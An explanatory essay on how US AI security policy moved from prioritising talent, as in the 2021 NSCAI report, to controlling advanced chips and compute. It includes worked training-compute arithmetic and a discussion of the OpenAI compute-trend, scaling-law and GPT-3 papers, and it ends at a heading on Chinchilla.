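# From talent to compute as the central lever of US AI security strategy

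## What talent, chips and computing power mean as instruments of policy

In recent years the United States government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, and above all as a field in which it wants to stay ahead of China. Between 2019 and 2021, its main plan for doing so gave priority to talent, meaning the researchers, engineers and technically trained officials who build, use or judge AI systems, and to the research funding that supports them. By the end of 2022, its strongest instrument was control over advanced chips and the computing power, or compute, they supply. Talent and compute are both levers because a government can expand them at home or deny them to a rival in the hope of changing who leads.

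### The inputs to machine learning

Nearly all the AI systems at issue are built with machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning has three technical inputs: algorithms, data and compute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, calls them the AI triad. Algorithms are the methods, including the structure of the model and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Data is what the model learns from, which is mostly text for a language model. Compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic.

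AI depends on people to devise the algorithms, collect and label the data, design the chips and run the training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models now use. Its inventors contributed a new idea, while using about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. Such ideas improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Talent and compute can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a country short of chips may make up some of the gap with good researchers.

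### What an AI chip does, and how to count training compute

The central processing unit (CPU) in an ordinary computer handles many kinds of instructions, largely one after another. Training an AI model is much more repetitive. It requires vast numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on each other's results, so AI chips can do many of them at once. These chips also use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to process, and they speed up access to memory. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

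CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs at AI work, and equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement at the industry's historical pace. Old AI chips are a poor substitute for new ones because their larger transistors use more electricity. CSET estimated that relying on them raised total costs at least tenfold. This is why the policy argument is mostly about the newest chips rather than the cheap ones in cars and washing machines.

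Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a way to work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

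Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Assuming 30 percent utilisation:

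2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A single V100 would have needed almost seven years for this. With 250 of them the job takes ten days.

The same arithmetic shows why frontier models need thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 60,000 times the ImageGPT figure. One V100 would need more than 400,000 years to do this. Even a chip ten times as fast would take about 42,000 years, so a developer who wanted the model within nine months would need around 56,000 such chips. Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than nine months would not be worthwhile. A developer who wants more training compute therefore ends up buying more or better chips.

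The chips also have to work as one machine, exchanging intermediate results over very fast connections, so they must be housed together in a data center with a large power supply. An installation the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, is hard to hide. The site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion.

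When a developer does not disclose its hardware, outsiders can estimate training compute from the model itself. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. Epoch AI gives its most confident estimates a margin of a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones, including its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, a factor of about 31. Chips are easier to measure, since anyone can count them and test their speed, so the October 2022 export rule was based mainly on the properties of chips.

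### Who makes the chips

US companies dominate the design of AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but it outsources manufacturing, mainly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2020, TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC still makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on equipment from other companies. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The other leading equipment suppliers are three US firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo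 Electron. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which draws on industry figures for 2024, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

A choke point is a stage of a supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. The chip supply chain has several, and in 2020 China could be cut off at most of them. CSET found that Chinese designers of AI chips were far behind, depended on US design software, and sent their designs to factories outside China. A country that loses access can't quickly build its own supply, since a new advanced factory takes two to four years even for TSMC, which can buy all the equipment it wants.

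Some of these choke points, however, are outside the United States. The most important factories are in Taiwan, and the most important machine is made in the Netherlands. To use these choke points, the United States must either persuade its allies or rely on a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

### Promoting an input and denying it

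CSET's *The Policy Playbook*, a guide to the government's tools, distinguishes policies that help a country's own innovators "run faster" from policies that slow an adversary down. Applied to talent and chips, and with the question of who has the power to act added, the main tools fall out like this:

| | Promoting it at home | Denying it to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Research grants and scholarships (Congress provides the money); higher visa caps (Congress); longer work permission for foreign graduates (executive); federal hiring (executive, within budgets and pay rules that Congress sets) | Visa vetting and refusals (executive); licences for sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals (executive) |
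| Chips | Factory subsidies and tax credits (Congress); subsidised compute for researchers (Congress provides the money) | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment (executive) |

Most of the measures in the promoting column require Congress to act. The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, has an annual cap set by statute, so the expansion that the Aspen Institute (2024) proposed to keep top AI researchers would take a new law. The executive has more room with Optional Practical Training, because it can rewrite the regulations that created the program. Optional Practical Training lets most foreign students work for one year after they graduate, and those with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics for three. Scholarships can also require government service in return, as the CyberCorps program does when it funds cybersecurity degrees.

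To promote chip manufacturing in the United States, Congress provided $39 billion in subsidies for building semiconductor factories and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It has provided far less for researchers who need compute. Congress approved $30 million to continue the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, through fiscal year 2026. CNAS compared that amount with the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest in AI in the same year.

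A government can withhold chips more easily than people. It can count chips and stop them at a border, and a chip that one user is running is not available to another. Once algorithms and data are published, they are hard to contain, and many people can use them at once. US officials tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. People fall somewhere in between. Sastry and colleagues rate talent "medium" for how easily a government can detect or withhold it and "low" for how easily anyone can measure it, while compute gets "high" on every count. They add that civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control researchers. The difference between chips and people does not depend on these ratings, which are judgments from a paper that argues for governing AI through compute and appeared after the United States had begun to do so.

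A single policy can also serve both purposes. An engineer who leaves China for California strengthens the US workforce and may weaken the Chinese one, so CSET lists immigration under both promotion and denial. Refusing a visa on security grounds keeps know-how from a rival, but the United States loses a researcher who might have stayed. US law also restricts the transfer of know-how through the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it and may need a licence.

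The executive has unusually free power over exports. The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce, and Congress has handed part of it to the President, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike the laws before it, the 2018 Act has no expiry date, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study for Congress's research service. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and for years afterwards presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, the President "shall control" exports of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether the exporter is American or foreign. The Code's *Statement of policy* section limits controls to what is necessary for national security or foreign policy, and requires full consideration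 of the effect on the US economy. But its *Administrative procedure* section exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law on rulemaking and judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces these rules, can therefore put a rule into effect without first inviting public comment, and a company that objects has only narrow grounds for going to court.

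Day to day, export controls work through licences. An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the item, the recipient and the intended use. Under *Part 750*, the BIS regulation on licensing, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process is allowed 90 days, not counting several kinds of delay. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. BIS can also announce in advance that it will refuse most applications for a given country, which makes the licensing requirement close to a ban.

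Export controls cost the Treasury little, and most of their expense falls on the companies that lose sales. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, shows that BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million. The branch that reviews licences and writes the rules had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013. The thin staffing is also a weakness, because people are needed to read the applications and check where the chips went.

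It was not obvious in advance that chip controls would become the main policy tool. *AI Policy Levers*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI, ranked the US government's tools by how likely it was to use them on AI for national security purposes. Federal research spending came first, restrictions on foreign investment second, export controls third, and longer visa pathways for skilled workers fifth. A government can recruit researchers and restrict chips at the same time, so a need to choose between them does not explain why chip controls overtook the effort to attract, train and hire people.

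## The AI commission's 2021 report and the priority it gave to talent

The fullest case for making talent the first priority came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission published its final report, of about 750 pages, in March 2021. NSCAI's online overview, *The Final Report*, lists 16 chapters, eight on defense and the government's own use of AI and eight on the technology competition with China. Each half has a chapter on talent. Separate "blueprints" give the steps that Congress, the President and the agencies would have to take.

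In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work named four areas for action: leadership, talent, hardware and investment in innovation. They called the government's lack of skilled people "the single greatest inhibitor" to buying, building and using AI for national security. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that Work summarized the report under the same four pillars, and that much of it rests on the idea that nothing will happen without the right people. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Schmidt said when the report came out that winning in AI would take "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", a list that does not include chips.

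### Two shortages of people

In *Technical Talent in Government*, its chapter on the federal workforce, NSCAI predicted that the winner of the AI competition would be "the side with the best, most diverse and tech-savvy talent" rather than the side with the best technology. It also judged that a shortage of such people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies was the greatest impediment to the United States being "AI-ready by 2025".

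The judgement about 2025 is narrower than the prediction about which country leads in AI, because it concerns whether American agencies can put AI to use. According to NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, the Defense Department needed common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, faster purchasing and new ideas about how to fight. The department could have all the chips it wanted and still lack most of these, and reducing China's supply of chips would not make it any readier. Part of the case for talent was therefore unrelated to the problem that chip controls address.

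The commission had decent evidence that government was short of technologists. Hiring was slow, security clearances were slower, and private employers paid more. But the commission thought pay was a smaller obstacle than the widespread belief, too often correct, that technologists in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools. That finding came from staff discussions with two Pentagon technology groups in 2019, so it is informed opinion rather than a measurement. The commission also rejected the idea that agencies could leave all software development to contractors. An agency without its own technical staff eventually can't judge the quality of what it buys.

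The evidence that talent would decide the contest with China was weaker. The commission cited more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020, against 71,000 computer science graduates a year. This compares all the vacancies at one moment with a single year's graduates, and it leaves out immigrants and people who learned to program without a computer science degree. The figures came from Code.org, a nonprofit that campaigns for computer science teaching. They show strong demand for programmers but provide little evidence about who will make the next advance in AI.

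NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* also based its case for talent on the structure of the technology. It described AI as a "stack" of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration, and called talent the most essential because people create and manage everything else. That is true of almost any technology, and the stack doesn't show which input is scarce or which one a government can change. A government needs to know both to choose a lever.

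### Recruits for the government

Some proposals were for technologists who already worked in government. Departments would set up a Digital Corps modeled on the Army's Medical Corps, which exists because the Army's ordinary personnel system does not suit doctors. The corps would train its members, place them in agency jobs, manage their careers and set its own standards for promotion. The agencies would create the jobs and direct the daily work. NSCAI also wanted new civilian career fields in software development, data science and AI.

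The National Reserve Digital Corps was for people who would not leave their private jobs. Members would work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers, each attached to an agency's Digital Corps. This matches the traditional commitment of US military reservists (one weekend a month and two weeks a year). At that rate, six or seven reservists do the work of one full-time employee, and the commission accepted that they could not replace full-time staff. It expected them to help with purchasing, sort data, teach staff and keep agencies in touch with industry.

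The commission did not think recruiting alone would end the government's talent shortage, so its most ambitious proposal was to create a United States Digital Service Academy. The academy would be an accredited university with public and private funding, under a new independent federal agency. A board from several agencies would decide what skills the government needed, with advice from technology companies and universities. The academy would be modeled on the five military academies, but its graduates would take civilian jobs across the government.

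The academy could not have helped meet the 2025 deadline, because even if it had opened in 2022, its first four-year students would have graduated in 2026. Faster hiring and the reserve might have made some difference by 2025, but the reserve could supply only part-time help.

### Students, immigrants and research money

For the country as a whole, the commission wanted a second National Defense Education Act. Congress passed the original in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and authorised more than $1 billion for student loans, fellowships and schools. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* points out that college enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. The 1958 act doesn't account for all of that growth, since the large generation born after the war reached college age in the same decade.

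The new act would pay for 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 PhD fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) over five years. Students would get full tuition, room and board, and a stipend of $40,000 a year for undergraduates or $70,000 for graduate students. The total would be $7.2 billion, or roughly $236,000 per award. The act would also fund after-school programs, summer courses and teacher training.

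Students take years to train, and immigration could work faster. NSCAI proposed a green card (permanent residence) for every foreign student who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited US university, had a job offer in the field and posed no security risk. These green cards would not count against the existing caps. Fewer than half of the 140,000 employment-based green cards available each year went to the workers themselves. The commission wanted to double the total to 280,000, which Congress could have done by changing one number in the statute.

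The commission proposed two new visas, one for entrepreneurs and one for people working in "emerging and disruptive" technologies. The National Science Foundation would update the list of technologies every three years. Without waiting for Congress, the immigration service could make the O-1 visa easier to get. This visa is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap, but applicants had to meet three of eight criteria, which suited academics better than engineers in industry.

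The commission also saw immigration as a way to weaken China, and wrote that green cards for PhD graduates could force China into a domestic dilemma. Yet in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* chapter, it noted that 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese doctoral students it had in mind already stayed in the United States after graduating. For that group, automatic green cards would add less than the plan implied, unless they persuaded more people to come. In the same chapter, the commission called for special review of visa applications from researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions.

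The largest sums were for research. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Blueprint for Action* contains most of the targets. The American Institute of Physics reported the Defense Department figure, and Schmidt and Work gave the amount for chip factories.

| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Non-defense AI research | $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 |
| Defense Department AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 |
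| National Technology Foundation, a new agency to turn research into working technology | $20 billion a year by fiscal 2026, covering AI and seven other fields |
| Incentives for chip factories | About $35 billion |
| Scholarships, fellowships and postdoctoral positions | $7.2 billion over five years |
| Thirty more national AI research institutes | $600 million over five years |

The commission wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission also wanted federal research spending across all fields to reach at least 1 percent of gross domestic product.

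Much of this research money also served talent policy. NSCAI worried that professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, and wanted fellowships to keep them. An AI Innovator Award would give a top researcher about $5.5 million over five years without requiring fixed results, and up to 100 people could hold one at a time. The scholarships would have cost only about a fifth as much as the chip incentives. The commission put talent first in its reasoning, but talent came first in its budget only if research funding counts as spending on people.

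Some commissioners, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had a commercial interest in the outcome because their companies hire foreign engineers and sell cloud computing. That is a reason to read the visa and research proposals with some care, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong, and the members from universities and government also signed the report.

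### Chips at home and chipmaking equipment abroad

The commission worried about chips because the United States depended on Taiwan for them. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, separated from China by only 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and a blockade would cost far more. The $35 billion was meant to bring advanced manufacturing back to the United States.

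In the microelectronics chapter, the commission also proposed a 40 percent refundable tax credit for investment in chip factories. A company that spent $10 billion on a plant would get $4 billion back, even if it owed less than that in tax. Congress set the credit at 25 percent in 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in July 2025, according to an update to *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

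The commission's stated goal was to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. A generation is roughly one step in shrinking the circuits on a chip, such as from the "7 nanometer" process to the "5 nanometer" one. To widen the lead, the commission meant to speed up American manufacturing with subsidies and slow Chinese manufacturing with controls on equipment.

NSCAI's *Technology Protection Blueprint for Action* details the controls, which mainly targeted lithography machines. Chipmaking equipment was a choke point because China bought 29 percent of the world's imports of it between 2014 and 2018, and none of the largest or most sophisticated makers was Chinese. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would all presume against granting licences for extreme ultraviolet machines, the only ones that could mass-produce chips at 5 nanometers, and for the older argon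 fluoride immersion machines, which could still reach 16 nanometers and below. Denying China these machines and their specialised parts would also make it harder for China to repair the ones it already had.

The Trump administration had tried something similar. In 2019 it pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and the contract expired before the machine arrived. The commission wanted a lasting policy shared by the allies, and it saw subsidies as a way to help achieve one. New American factories would need equipment, so Dutch and Japanese suppliers could make up some of the sales they lost in China. If existing controls proved not to have slowed China down, the United States could consider working with Japan and the United Kingdom to control other equipment, such as atomic layer etching tools.

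The commission took these choke points seriously. One of its officials told Reuters, when speaking about China's promotion of authoritarian rule abroad, that "It boils down to semiconductors" (*US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, carried by The Financial Express).

### What the commission would have done about AI chips

NSCAI proposed much weaker rules for AI chips themselves. An American company selling high-end AI chips to China would have to certify that nobody would use them for designated human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance. It would also report its chip sales to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter, with quantities and buyers. These duties would apply only to chips above a performance threshold, which the Commerce Department would raise as chips improved.

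The commission wrote that the requirements "would not substantially delay sales", and conceded that such controls would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. A Chinese company could have bought thousands of GPUs to train a large language model, provided the seller gave the certificate, and the US government might have heard about it months later. The October 2022 rule also used performance thresholds, but to decide which chips needed a licence for sale to China.

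The commission did think chips mattered for AI, and wrote that countries with greater access to high-end chips would have "an inherent advantage" in deploying it. Abdelhady, a lawyer who quotes this passage in *AI Semiconductor Export Controls*, calls the commission's approach to export controls indirect because it aimed to limit what other countries could do with AI by restricting the equipment used to make the hardware. The blueprint gives a commercial reason for not restricting the chips themselves, which is that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would substantially damage American chip companies and might leave the United States less competitive overall.

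There was also a strategic reason. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* had described AI chips as "not yet a promising target", because a country that lost access to them but could still buy chipmaking equipment would build its own factories. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on the commission. Under the draft executive order that NSCAI attached to its blueprint, officials should similarly consider how long a rival would need to develop a domestic alternative. Chip controls alone give a rival a reason to start developing one, and equipment controls make that take longer.

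The same draft order includes the principle that export controls "cannot supplant investment and innovation". The commission believed controls could slow a competitor but not stop it, and it called the ability to out-innovate competitors the "dominant component" of any strategy in its chapter on technology protection.

The commission found that the talent shortage also affected the export controls it favoured, because the Commerce Department lacked the technical staff to design good rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed controls, but by March 2021 Commerce had not named any. Its advisory committee on emerging technology, which had about 20 outside experts, did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The commission wanted a network of federally funded research centers to supply the missing expertise.

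### The assumption that AI tools would spread widely

These choices rested on the view that nearly anyone could obtain AI. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the commission expected AI capabilities to proliferate on a large scale. It wrote that many national security uses would need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise". Algorithms were often accessible, and the hardware was "off-the-shelf" and in most cases available to consumers, as with GPUs.

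NSCAI kept this view in its final report, writing that the computing behind machine learning "has become widely available", which put AI "in the hands of the technical and non-technical alike". In its summary, the commission warned that cheap commercial applications, from deepfakes to lethal drones, were becoming available to rogue states, terrorists and criminals. Schmidt and Work described AI as "diffusing rapidly".

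If this is right, controls on AI chips can't achieve much. No licensing office can keep track of a product that consumers buy in shops, and an adversary that needs only a few will get them. Advantage then goes to whoever makes the best use of tools that everyone has. In the draft, NSCAI described putting AI to use as "a slog even after the science is settled", because someone has to prepare the data, adapt old equipment and change how an organisation works. That takes skilled people, so a government that accepts the premise has good reason to focus on recruiting and training them. It also has to plan for enemies who have AI, which explains the urgency about 2025. The commission applied the premise directly to export controls in its chapter on technology protection, where it called existing controls "imperfect instruments", partly because many of the AI components most important to national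 security were also commonplace in the commercial sector.

The premise that AI hardware is "generally available" holds up well for the commission's own examples, such as deepfakes, which can be made on an ordinary GPU. It fails for training large models, and already did in 2020, when training ImageGPT would have taken a single data center chip almost seven years. Availability depends on how much hardware a buyer needs, because one GPU is easy to buy, but ten thousand of them, with a suitable building and power supply, are not.

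The commission's draft described cutting-edge deep learning as "often prohibitively expensive". Schmidt and Work wrote that the need for computing power at the cutting edge was soaring, and they feared that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. The commission responded with a domestic proposal, a National AI Research Infrastructure that would provide shared cloud computing, data and test facilities so that American universities and smaller companies would not fall behind the largest ones. The same facts could have supported an argument for denying China chips in bulk, but the commission did not draw that conclusion from them.

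NSCAI may have given priority to talent partly because it expected progress to come mainly from new ideas. It predicted that the next decade of research would be about building existing knowledge into AI systems, finding new ways to learn and making systems more robust. It also hoped that new methods would reduce the computation needed for training. Its blueprint on innovation lists 11 priorities for federal research, and training larger models is not among them. This omission is limited evidence of what the commission expected, because the list was for work that private companies might neglect. If progress depends mainly on new ideas, it makes sense to compete for the researchers who have them, and spending $5.5 million on each of the best ones is easy to justify.

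The commission did notice GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had published in 2020, which was evidence for prioritizing compute instead of talent. It cited the GPT-3 paper and remarked that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a human's. But it did not discuss how OpenAI had built GPT-3, largely by training a much bigger version of a model the company already had.

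## The scaling papers and the argument for computing power, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI had good reason to expect that a larger version of an existing model would perform better. In the two years before GPT-3, its researchers had measured how fast developers were increasing training compute, and then how much a language model improved with more of it. A few policy analysts, most of them at CSET, took these results to mean that chips were a stronger lever than Washington had realised.

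### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase.

The series starts with AlexNet, the image recognition system that made deep learning popular, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The analysis published with the chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, explains the methods. The researchers counted the operations a model needed where they could, and otherwise estimated them from the hardware, assuming a utilisation of about a third. AlexNet had trained for five or six days on two GPUs, which comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by the hardware estimate and 0.0054 by counting operations.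 A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters in a 300,000-fold trend.

"AI and Compute" selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so its trend describes the largest experiments and not the field as a whole. An appendix lists important work that needed very little compute, including the Transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. That is about 15 times as much as AlexNet and roughly a twenty-thousandth of what the trend implies for AlphaGo Zero.

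OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and less of it to faster chips. Epoch AI later attributed about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33 percent to longer training and 27 percent to better chips, in a breakdown cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A country without access to new AI chips would therefore lose the two factors, more chips and better chips, that had driven about two-thirds of the growth.

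OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest training runs in 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. It advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, since some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive, but it did not propose restricting anyone's access to chips.

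Two objections came quickly. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and questioned how long experiments could keep growing at that rate. *On AI and Compute* summarises Ben Garfinkel's objection that the returns to compute might be lower than people had assumed. They already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if that improvement had taken 300,000 times more compute, each further increase might improve AI less than they had expected. OpenAI's chart could not settle this because it plotted only the compute that went into the models.

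### The power law for loss

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformer language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then tested how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

They measured the test loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the test text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10 percent.

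The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

- L is the test loss per token.
- C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming that the developer spends it efficiently, with the best model size for the budget and enough data.
- C₀ is a fitted constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. It depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.
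- α is the exponent, about 0.050, which sets how fast the loss falls.

To see what a shortage of chips would do, suppose that a developer has only a tenth of the compute, C/10. Dividing the new loss by the old one cancels both C₀ and C:

(10 × C₀ / C)^0.05 ÷ (C₀ / C)^0.05 = 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12

A tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 12 percent, whatever the original budget was. With 10 petaflop/s-days the formula gives a loss of 2.37, and with one it gives 2.66, so the typical probability for the right token drops from 9.4 to 7.0 percent. A hundredfold cut raises the loss by 26 percent. A developer who wanted to halve the loss would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

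Garfinkel was right that returns diminish, and Kaplan and colleagues agreed. Their new finding was that the returns were predictable. A company could train a few small models, fit a line to the results and estimate how good a far more expensive model would be before paying for it, which makes a very large investment easier to justify.

At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling rate, the compute used in the biggest training runs grew tenfold in about 11 months. A country that knew the same methods as the leader but always had a tenth of its compute would be about 11 months behind in the models it could train, a significant but not decisive delay.

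Kaplan and colleagues also found that the details of a model's design made little difference. With the number of parameters fixed, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and barely affect the loss. This suggested that clever adjustments would gain little. But when they tested an older kind of network, the LSTM, it could not match the Transformer at predicting words late in a passage, where the model has to use much earlier text. The curve holds for a particular design, and researchers still have to invent better ones.

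Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the scaling law held, and called the relations with compute and model size "especially mysterious". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats such laws as local descriptions of data, since different conditions can give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their results, but calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because the predicted loss would by then be lower than the amount of training data could support.

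### GPT-3 as a test of the law

Four months later, OpenAI had a model within a factor of three of that point. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 was the largest. It had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2, and almost the same architecture. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives its training compute:

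6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days

Training GPT-3 on a single V100 chip at 30 percent utilisation would have taken about 270 years. The power law held for two more orders of magnitude in compute, with little or no deviation.

Brown and colleagues also tested what the models could do by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and asking for the next answer, without further training. In arithmetic, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and everything harder less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-3 scored 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80 percent on three-digit and about 25 percent on four-digit. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

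In another test, about 80 Americans per model tried to tell short machine-written news articles from human ones. They were right 86 percent of the time for articles from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent for the smallest GPT-3 model and 52 percent for the largest, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Scale did not help with everything. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, and a much smaller model with specialised training could still beat GPT-3. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, a model with 11 billion parameters trained for the task scored 37 percent, while GPT-3 scored 30 percent.

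The project also showed that mistakes in large training runs can be too expensive to fix. A software bug left some of the test questions in GPT-3's training data, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again without them. Brown and colleagues instead had to estimate how much the overlap had inflated the scores.

GPT-3 took skilled people as well as hardware. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a GPT-3 workshop, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. One of them compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different skills to build the equipment, run it and check the results. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. A country that wanted to copy it needed a very large cluster of chips and a few dozen specialists,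 a different talent problem from the one NSCAI hoped to solve with 25,000 undergraduate scholarships.

### What a lower loss is worth

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, not the abilities that lead people to buy or fear it. The arithmetic results show how loosely loss and ability can be connected. As the models grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, loss kept falling smoothly, while the ability to add three-digit numbers went from almost nothing to fairly reliable. Kaplan and colleagues had already left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and had noted that smooth improvement might hide what look like sudden changes in ability.

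This uncertainty also applies to chip controls. One can't tell from the formula whether a rival's models with a 12 percent higher loss would still do everything its armed forces want or would lack the one skill that makes a system usable.

The test text was also unrelated to military use. It came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of approval. Performance on books and Wikipedia improved in parallel, so the law is not limited to pages linked on Reddit, but predicting any of this text is different from finding a submarine or planning a supply route. A military planner would have had to test models on military tasks to learn how much ten times the compute would help, and neither OpenAI paper included such tests.

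### How Chinchilla changed the formula

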